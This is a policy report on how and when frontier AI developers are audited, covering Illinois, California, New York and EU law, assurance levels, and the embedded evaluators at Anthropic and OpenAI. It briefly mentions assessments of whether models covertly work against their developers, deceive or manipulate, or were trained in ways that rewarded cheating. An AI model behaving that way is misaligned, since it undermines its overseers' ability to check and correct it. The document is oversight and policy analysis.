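All these cases became known through a fire, a watchdog's complaint, an unusually critical auditor or a company's own report. They show that paper compliance and broken promises happen, but not how often, since nobody went back to investigate, for example, the certified factories that never caught fire.

Comparing developers by their published failures can be seriously misleading. Suppose one developer breaks its framework ten times in a year and finds and publishes eight of the breaches, while another breaks its framework 40 times and publishes only two. The second developer would appear to have a quarter as many breaches as the first, when it had four times as many. Anthropic's admission that it was three days late shows at least that somebody there was comparing the dates. A developer that has admitted no failures may have had none, or may not be checking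 for them.

To estimate how many failures an audit missed, an auditor has to check a random sample of files, including those that raised no suspicion. Suppose the first auditor passed 400 test records, and a second team rechecks 50 of them at random and finds that five should have failed. That suggests roughly one pass in ten is wrong, or about 40 in total, though with a sample this small the true number could easily be 15 or 90. The estimate also leaves out any test for which the developer never created a record.

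## What AI laws say about the timing of audits

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits, starting in 2028. Its law has no rule on advance notice of those audits. European officials can demand access to a model, but they must first ask in writing. European product law lets officials arrive unannounced, but this power mostly covers AI products rather than the models they run on.

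| Law | Who chooses the auditor | How often | Access owed | Notice | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Every year from 2028 | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | No rule | Up to $1m, then up to $3m per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No duty | No rule | No rule | The auditor can lose its registration |
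| EU AI Act, European Commission | The Commission | When it decides | Documents, information and the model | Written request with a deadline | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU product law, national authorities | The authority | When it decides | Premises and products | None needed | Depends on the duty broken |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. But Illinois legislators voted for the bill by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

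The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

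The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Because the law requires the developer to follow its own framework, the auditor has to examine conduct as well as documents. The audit also covers the report that the developer must publish with each new model, the ban on misleading statements about risk, and the summaries of risks from internal use that the developer sends to the state, normally every three months.

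The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section of the Act, so the compulsory audit doesn't cover it. An auditor would still check whether the company followed the incident procedure in its own framework. But it seems a pity that the audit leaves out the reporting deadline, because the delay between discovering and reporting an incident is one of the easier things to establish from dated records.

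The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still want to please the developer in order to be hired again. The trial in Gujarat gives reason to worry about this, and the Act doesn't limit how often a developer may change auditors.

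The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. A methods section must describe what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may learn from it whether the auditor or the company picked the sample.

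Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

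### A yearly rhythm with few fixed dates

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, because the 30 days start when the developer receives the report. It also does not define "annually". If the word means once in each calendar year, a developer could hire auditors in January 2028 and then in December 2029, almost two years apart.

An audit in January 2028 would also have very little to examine, since the duty to follow a framework starts on the same day as the duty to be audited. Companies that the law covers only later have slightly more time to prepare. If a company that has trained a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029, and the audit duty begins 90 days later, on 1 April.

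The period that each audit covers probably matters more than any of these dates. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of online platforms to examine the whole period since the last audit. Illinois has no equivalent rule, so an auditor might check twelve months of records or only the most recent ones, though auditing standards may lead auditors to cover the full year. A full year of records would reveal improvements made only for the audit, even if the company had known the date for months, while a check of the latest month would miss them.

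Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial could be very useful to a company that has never kept proper records of its release decisions. It also means that the first official auditors will see companies that have already practised for the audit.

### Could an Illinois auditor arrive unannounced?

The Act gives the auditor "access to all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The clause neither forbids unannounced visits nor entitles the auditor to make them, though a developer and an auditor could agree to them in their contract. An auditor might also argue that the Act's reference to "best practices" supports unannounced visits, but that argument would be hard to make until the profession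 has adopted such visits.

The clause would make it difficult to carry out a surprise audit that the developer didn't want. It gives the auditor a right to "materials", but no express right to enter offices, interview staff or test running systems. An auditor could perhaps argue that a live system should be included as reasonably necessary, but "materials" does not naturally cover interviews. The clause also sets no deadline, so a developer that took two weeks to hand over a log would in effect have two weeks' notice.

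The developer may also impose security protocols to protect its secrets, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying, and keeping or removing material. These protocols are reasonable for model weights or dangerous test results. They could hinder an audit of ordinary alert logs, because an auditor on a surprise visit would often want to copy the logs at once and interview people later. The auditor could take a digital fingerprint of the logs instead, but a company lawyer might object to that too, so the contract would need to allow fingerprinting.

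A more serious gap is that the Act requires the developer to keep the audit report for years, but not the test logs and meeting records on which the report depends. A company that deletes its monitoring logs after four weeks could give the auditor every log it has and still leave most of the year unexamined. The auditor could criticise this as a weakness in internal controls, which the report must assess in detail, but that would not restore the deleted logs.

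The regular summaries to the state may help a little. Like the mailbox used in nuclear inspections, they commit the developer to an account before it knows what an auditor will check. If a summary sent in May describes four assessments of a model used inside the company, an auditor in November can ask for the records of all four. The summaries are weaker than the mailbox because a quarterly summary contains far less than a daily record. The developer can also propose a different, reasonable schedule.

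The Illinois Act gives state officials no new power to conduct their own inspections of developers. The agency and the attorney general can ask to see the audit report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The Act doesn't let them send someone else to inspect the developer, even if they suspect that the auditor saw only what the developer wanted to show.

Stricter rules on notice could reach Illinois in one way. A developer can comply with the Act by meeting a federal standard that the state agency has designated as equivalent or stricter, and such a standard must include independent audits. A federal law with unannounced audits could qualify, but a developer that preferred more notice could choose the Illinois audit instead.

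### How far the Illinois penalties deter

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue. A developer can be penalized for having no audit, making misleading statements, failing to publish a required document or report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The law doesn't list refusing to show the auditor a particular record as a violation. The attorney general could argue that an obstructed audit doesn't meet the law's audit requirement, but a developer might reasonably bet that withholding one file would never lead to a lawsuit.

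For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The earlier example of a developer facing one surprise visit a year used a fine of $26 million. If the fine were instead the Illinois maximum of $3 million, and the auditor saw only the week of the visit, the expected fine would fall to about $58,000 a week. A shortcut that saves $300,000 a week would then be profitable all year, so surprise visits alone would achieve little with fines this low.

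Complete records would achieve more, but how much depends on how a court counts violations. For the developer that made 20 releases in a year and whose safety committee met before only 12 of them, the maximum penalty is $1 million if a court treats the eight missed meetings as one first violation, and $22 million if it treats them as eight violations, seven of them "subsequent". The Act doesn't specify which count is right when an auditor discovers all eight together.

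If each missed meeting counted separately, a company that had already missed one would still have a reason to hold the next, even if it knew exactly when the auditor would come. This assumes that the minutes are genuine and that the attorney general goes to court.

The published report may be a larger penalty than the fine. A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals could lose more from a public finding that it ignored its safety framework than from a fine of $3 million. Nobody knows yet, because the first reports are well over a year away. The effect will also depend on how much of the reports developers redact.

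### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a frontier developer to have an audit.

The first, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for recognition, what qualifications they need and when they can lose it. Auditors can charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their pay can't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any company to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

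A company that volunteers for an audit can choose when to have it, which is probably the weakest kind of timing. A company might still volunteer because an audit could help it in a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI model harmed them, a court can consider that the developer was audited to a recognised standard, although this doesn't decide the case.

The first draft of SB 813 offered developers a much bigger reward. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone then sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

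That presumption applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury, and the private body could withdraw the certificate. A developer could therefore have lost the presumption at any time, at least if the certifier kept monitoring between audits. The developer would also have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the presumption and later dropped a plan for a state commission on AI standards.

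The agency could still use SB 813 to encourage less predictable audits. Applicants have to describe their methods, so the agency could ask how they choose audit dates and samples. But it couldn't make a developer accept an auditor who insists on coming unannounced.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't assess their own work, and nobody may take part in an audit of a matter for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

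The rules on auditors moving to companies they have audited are weaker. An earlier version of the law banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start job talks the day after finishing.

Auditors must file their standard operating procedure, and the agency will publish it, apart from trade secrets. Developers will be able to study how each auditor works, which could give them some notice of what an audit will cover. Publication could do a lot of harm if the procedure always starts with the same five controls, but it does none if the procedure relies on random selection, since knowing that an auditor will draw 20 test records at random doesn't help anyone guess which 20.

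The auditor's report must also describe any material gaps in evidence or access. If an auditor asked for a log on Monday and got it on Thursday with some entries missing, the report would have to mention the missing entries if they were material. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so outsiders may never read about the gap. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator could check its work. Licensed accounting firms can follow their own professional standards in place of most of the rules on reports and independence.

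An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its place on the register, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as groundwork for future audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If California adds a duty to be audited, it will need to decide on advance notice of audits, because neither law does so now.

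### New York's law without an audit

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as Illinois does, but Levi and colleagues confirm that the Act does not require audits. The bill as introduced in 2025 would have required an annual third-party audit, and legislators removed this requirement before the final version. An audit would have let outsiders check whether developers were reporting the incidents they knew about. Without one, the state depends largely on developers' own reports and on employees who come forward.

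### Requests and inspections in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on officials instead of auditors hired by the developer. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

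The Commission normally begins by asking the developer for documents or other information. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In either case it first consults a board of representatives from the member states.

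To get access to the model, which can include access to its source code, the Commission has to send another request that gives its reasons and sets a deadline. By then the developer knows the subject of the evaluation and roughly when it will start. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so the notice could in principle be short, but the Commission has to give some.

Advance notice makes little difference to a test of a saved model, but it would let a developer tighten the filters and monitoring around the model. The AI Office could guard against this by testing the public product through an ordinary customer account before it writes to the company, much as the mystery shoppers did in Chile.

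European officials can demand documents about how a developer monitors its models. But their power to evaluate models doesn't include a right to enter the developer's offices, so they can't use it to check in person whether anyone is reading the alerts.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the Illinois law, the AI Act expressly lists refusing access to the model as a reason for a fine, so a developer that stalls a European evaluation runs a much clearer risk of a fine than one that withholds a file from its Illinois auditor.

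The power to carry out surprise inspections comes from a different law, the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which national authorities use to check products such as toys and machinery. It lets them inspect business premises without notice and obtain samples under a false identity. The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and lets authorities conduct some inspections remotely.

National authorities must use these powers proportionately, and in some countries they may need a court's permission. The powers apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as software for ranking job applicants. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on the general-purpose models underneath. A national inspector could therefore arrive unannounced at a firm that sells such software, but not at a frontier developer to check how it tested whether a model could help someone make biological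 weapons.

The two sets of powers overlap when the same company makes both the model and the product, as with most well-known chatbots. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product, which seem to include unannounced inspections. An inspection would have to concern the obligations that apply to the chatbot itself, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. It is unclear whether officials could use what they saw on such a visit in a case about the underlying model.

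Another obstacle is that American developers do much of their testing and record-keeping in the United States, where European inspectors can't enter an office without permission. A remote inspection could avoid this problem if the company had to open its systems within hours. But somebody at the company would still have to set up the connection, and could warn colleagues while doing it.

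## Voluntary commitments and proposals for auditors, inspectors and embedded evaluators

These laws mostly don't specify whether auditors must give advance notice, so for now that depends on what developers voluntarily agree to. Outsiders have proposed stricter arrangements, but few address advance notice. Charnock and colleagues would let an embedded evaluator decide when to make an unannounced assessment, and Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections only in the most demanding of their four kinds of audit.

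### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues assign each audit to one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of the audit report know how far they can rely on it. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; read some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
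| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Read samples of logs and decision records; interview staff; repeat some of the developer's tests | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Examine any system or decision; read internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
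| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Use tamper-evident logs and hardware checks; send in several independent teams; inspect without notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. A leading company could be defined as one that has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best available. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

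At each higher level, the auditor has to trust the developer less. Suppose a developer says that its safety committee approved a release. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the statement, while an AAL-2 auditor would ask for the decision record and interview some of the people involved. An AAL-3 auditor would have followed the decision as it was made. An AAL-4 auditor would consider that the record might be forged and check it against logs that nobody can alter without being detected.

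There seems to be no strong reason to wait for AAL-4 before trying unannounced inspections. They fit naturally in that level, which assumes that the developer may be trying to deceive the auditor, but they could also help when no one intends to deceive. Staff who catch up on missing signatures before an audit may think of it as ordinary preparation, and an AAL-2 auditor who assumes that the sampled records are typical would still be misled. Unannounced inspections also need none of the new technology that puts AAL-4 out of reach for now. American workplace inspectors need only a badge and, if the employer refuses entry, a warrant.

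Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. They suggest a thorough review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a release or an incident, and automated monitoring of settings that can change from day to day. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against the company (an adverse inference). This would give companies less reason to turn away an auditor who arrives unannounced.

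### Reviews for outsiders and audits for the board

Homewood and colleagues address the narrower question of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The outside reviewer they describe checks yes-or-no controls but never chooses the review date. They discuss advance notice mainly when assessing regular review schedules.

Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit department that examines the work of the company's other departments and reports directly to the board. The company can staff it with employees, hire an outside firm, or put outside specialists under an internal head of audit.

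The head of audit proposes, and the board approves, a plan listing the systems, processes and governance arrangements that the audit department will review over the coming months. The plan starts from the largest risks instead of covering each department in turn. Gomez and colleagues say it could be set annually, set annually with periodic updates, or revised continuously. Managers who have seen a fixed annual plan know the scope of an audit long before it starts, but they know less if the plan is continuously revised. Advance notice is not among the four questions around which Gomez and colleagues organise their proposal: which risks to cover, who does the work, how often, and with what information.

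Internal auditors could see anything from organisation charts to incident records, logs and code. To protect the most sensitive material, the company could give auditors different levels of clearance, make them work in a secure "clean room", or limit how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer.

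Internal auditors already work in the developer's offices, so they could easily make unannounced visits. But they may work for the people whose decisions they review, and their findings go to the board. An internal audit could therefore greatly improve compliance without outsiders learning anything from it.

### Federal examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, wants the federal government to do the checking. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

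Government examiners would test these developers' models and inspect their safety practices. They would judge whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Only the government could make the second judgement. This would address a weakness of the European platform audits, in which auditors sometimes accepted a company's own definition of what the law required.

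Under ARI's proposal, a dedicated team would watch each developer over the long term, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. Scheduled review would be the main method, but a reported incident or a whistleblower's complaint could lead to an extra "for-cause" examination. ARI doesn't mention advance notice, which would probably matter most in these extra examinations. A developer that has just reported an incident can guess that examiners are coming, but one whose employee has secretly contacted the government may not expect them. If Congress required a written request with a deadline first, as the EU's AI Act does, examiners would lose the advantage of surprise.

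Private auditors could join later, once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. In the last of ARI's three phases, a developer would choose one auditor for each area of risk and the government would assign a second. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review, so a lenient auditor might be exposed, as under the back-checks in Gujarat. Developers would pay the auditors' fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer, and would rotate both private auditors and government teams.

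### Inspectors from a rival country

Supporters of an international slowdown in AI have proposed "whole-lab inspection", under which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the material. This would let them check, for example, whether the largest computing jobs consisted of AI systems developing better AI systems. The proposal doesn't discuss advance notice, because the inspectors would be there all the time.

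Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China may need AAL-4 audits, which would rely on technology that doesn't yet work well enough. Supporters of whole-lab inspection think human inspectors could do most of this auditing now, because a large training run would be very hard to hide from people reading the logs and standing beside the staff. That is plausible for a project that needs hundreds of employees and a large share of a company's chips, but less convincing for a small, important experiment by five people.

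Governments could look for projects outside the inspected companies by comparing chip sales with the chips at declared sites. If suppliers had sold a country a million chips and inspectors could account for only 900,000, its government would have to explain the rest. Critics reply that the missing chips could be at classified sites and that national security agencies would resist letting anyone in. The other side could still threaten trade restrictions or sabotage, but inspectors would then no longer be doing the verification.

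Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an inspector who can read all of a company's code would learn far more, and faster, than most spies. Supporters argue that inspectors would reveal little that foreign spies couldn't steal anyway, but a company that loses some secrets to spies still has reason not to hand over the rest.

### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI backed the idea of a permanent outside presence in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge.

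Both companies spoke of "employee-like" access. If they meant it literally, evaluators would mostly not have to give notice. Employees can usually open a shared document or ask a colleague a question without applying in advance. An evaluator who could do the same would choose what to look at and when, and the developer would find out afterwards, if at all.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let these evaluators disclose the terms of their access and control what they publish. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies and no payment that depends on their findings.

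Eleven days later, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't set a schedule or a rule on advance notice, so a company could satisfy it with a single announced audit. CNBC reported that funding, access and reporting were still unsettled.

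### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. It is hard to see how this meets the open letter's condition on other commercial business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had also started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.

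METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Using the same period for every company makes them easier to compare, but they all know when it begins and ends.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the company's plans with terms that the assessors and journalists have described.

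| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
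| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Critics instead compared it with Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of employee-level access. Transluce, one of the assessors, likewise describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

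The OpenAI pilots are closer to lengthy announced audits than to a permanent presence. Transluce said on 13 November that its six weeks would start in early December, so OpenAI had at least two weeks' notice and knows roughly when the assessors will leave. The notice probably does little harm to the part of the work in which Transluce reads transcripts from earlier training and testing, provided OpenAI doesn't control which ones it gets. But six weeks with known dates would be a poor guide to how carefully staff normally run these tests. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

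### What permanent presence solves

A permanent evaluator has time to read more of a developer's logs than a short-term investigator can, and to return to anything that seems odd. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

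Permanently embedded evaluators also don't have to arrive at the company for each check, though they still have to arrive at each team. If six evaluators work in a company with 120 teams, and each week they pick six teams at random to spend the week with, each team has a 5% chance of being checked in the coming week, however recently it was last checked, and waits an average of 20 weeks between checks. Economists recommend this constant inspection hazard rate for keeping up effort, but it works only if the evaluators can visit teams without asking permission.

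Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If each decision took five working days, Transluce could make at most six successive requests in six weeks, and OpenAI would have a week's notice each time. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals but won't make OpenAI answer faster.

AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion in October: having a company's employees observe the evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Observers would let the company see what interests the evaluators, and staff might be reluctant to speak openly in front of an observing colleague. Barring simultaneous work is more reasonable,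 but few organisations have the necessary expertise. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might need separate teams that don't share what they learn.

Rotating evaluators, as ARI proposes and nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors, would add to this worry because an evaluator's next post might be at a competitor. Working on a government team between postings might help.

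### Who controls what evaluators hear and publish

Evaluators often learn about poor practice from employees. If a safety committee meets for five minutes and approves everything, the written record may look fine, but someone who was there can explain what happened. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learned in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

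This rule is fair to OpenAI because it stops an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact. But it also makes the hardest kind of paper compliance difficult to report, because often no independent record exists. An evaluator told about the five-minute meetings could look for calendar entries or video-call logs, if its access covers them.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals might make colleagues hesitate to approach an evaluator. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, the researcher who criticised the lack of access to Slack, on what evaluators would lose: "They help you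 find your blind spots."

The companies and evaluators also disagreed over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

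Some review by developers before publication is normal. SecureBio, for example, lets developers read its reports and point out confidential business information. But removing trade secrets can also remove evidence of a safety problem. If a developer trained a model in a way that rewarded cheating, the details may be both commercially valuable and the best evidence of the risk. Transluce's full report will at least go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see the unredacted evidence.

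Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which protects its independence, but someone else has to pay its staff. Brundage and colleagues want funding for AAL-3 audits to come from outside the audited company. A fund like ARI's would only partly achieve this, because developers would still pay the fees, though none of them could stop paying an auditor it disliked. Without a law, it is unclear who would make developers contribute.

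### Why developers want agreed dates and scope

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier AI developers, makes the case for planned assessments. It says that developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. It also says that assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and should first show that they can keep it secure. The report doesn't mention advance notice, but a developer that chooses when an assessment happens would know about it in advance.

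Developers and outside assessors have good practical reasons to plan some assessments together. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor who arrived unannounced might find a half-trained model that the developer will never release, and testing it would reveal little about the finished one. The Forum also argues that outsiders can help most with the design of a test early on, while the developer can still change it. An assessor who made a surprise visit after the test could only report flaws in its design.

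Few experts understand both AI testing and a field such as biological weapons. If one of them spends a week waiting for computing power or a missing password, they can't examine another company that week. Agreeing on an audit date in advance avoids much of this waiting, though a developer could also keep a test environment ready all year.

OpenAI wants companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts. If they publish the agreement, it can protect the public as well as the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas that Apollo will examine, including whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control. If Apollo's reports cover only three, readers can ask why the fourth is missing. If the scope were unpublished, a company could steer an assessor away from an awkward subject without outsiders knowing.

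But most of these arguments are about testing models. The Forum's report expressly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance, and it acknowledges that documents show how a developer intends its safeguards to work but not how they work in practice. A developer needs less time to let an auditor check whether staff read recent monitoring alerts than to prepare the right model for a biologist to test.

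## Matching notice to the record or practice being audited

How much warning an auditor can safely give depends on how long staff would need to fix or disguise a fault. A developer may need a week to prepare a model for a biologist, but it can remove a name from an access list in a minute. If fixing or disguising the fault takes longer than the notice period, the auditor will still find it. Otherwise, the auditor has to give less notice or rely on a record that staff can't change.

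The notice periods suggested here are inferences from applying that rule to the evidence on inspections elsewhere, and nobody has tested them at an AI developer.

### How quickly staff can change each item

Developers can't easily change published documents before an audit, because outsiders keep copies. The law passed by the Illinois General Assembly will also require large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days and justify it. An auditor can therefore announce the review of these documents months ahead, which gives the developer time to find someone who can explain how it applies each rule.

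Evaluation logs last only as long as the developer keeps them. With two weeks' notice, staff can run a test they had skipped or add a missing signature. The auditor needs engineers on hand to repeat a test but not to read a log, so it makes sense to announce the date of the audit but not which records the auditor will check.

Staff can write the minutes of a release meeting in an afternoon, long after the meeting should have happened. Linking the minutes to other records helps guard against this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single dated ledger that links each test run to the approvals and waivers that followed. In many organisations this information is scattered across email threads, configuration files and experiment-tracking software. With the ledger, an auditor could see, for example, that a committee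 approved a release the day before the test results arrived.

Access controls determine, for example, who can open a model's weights. Gomez and colleagues expect them to change more slowly than the models themselves, so an audit of them should stay valid longer. But a setting that normally stays the same all year can still change in the minute before a visit. Reading policy documents is a poor substitute for inspecting the live system. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which in 2017 had risk registers and incident procedures but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

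Staffing can also change quickly. US nursing homes brought in extra staff when inspectors arrived, and a developer could move a few engineers onto reading alerts for two weeks. Payroll records would show that those engineers worked for the company all year, but not what they worked on. An auditor can check who handled the alerts in several randomly chosen weeks, or arrive unannounced and see who is handling them.

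An incident register has dated entries, so late reports are easy to spot if nobody has altered the dates. With notice, staff can send overdue notifications or soften the wording of entries. Staff need only a few hours to hand over the register, and the person who managed an incident can explain it later. If nobody entered an incident in the register, the auditor will have to find it in the system logs or hear about it from an employee.

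| Item | Does a trace last? | What staff could change in two weeks | Prepared staff needed? | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Yes, in outside copies | Rules for the future | Useful | Months |
| Evaluation logs | If the developer keeps them | Missing tests and signatures | To repeat a test | Months for the date, none for the sample |
| Release decisions and minutes | Partly | Missing minutes; what people say in interviews | For interviews | Hours for documents, days for interviews |
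| Access controls | Past settings, if logged | Current settings | One engineer on call | None |
| Staffing of safety work | Payroll yes, daily work less so | Who works on safety that fortnight | No | None |
| Incident reports | Yes, as dated entries | Late notifications, wording | To explain incidents later | Hours |

### Why the sample can matter more than the date

Suppose a developer has 200 evaluation records, of which 20 are defective, perhaps because a signature is missing. An auditor draws 20 records at random and recognises a defective one whenever it comes up. The chance of finding at least one is

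1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

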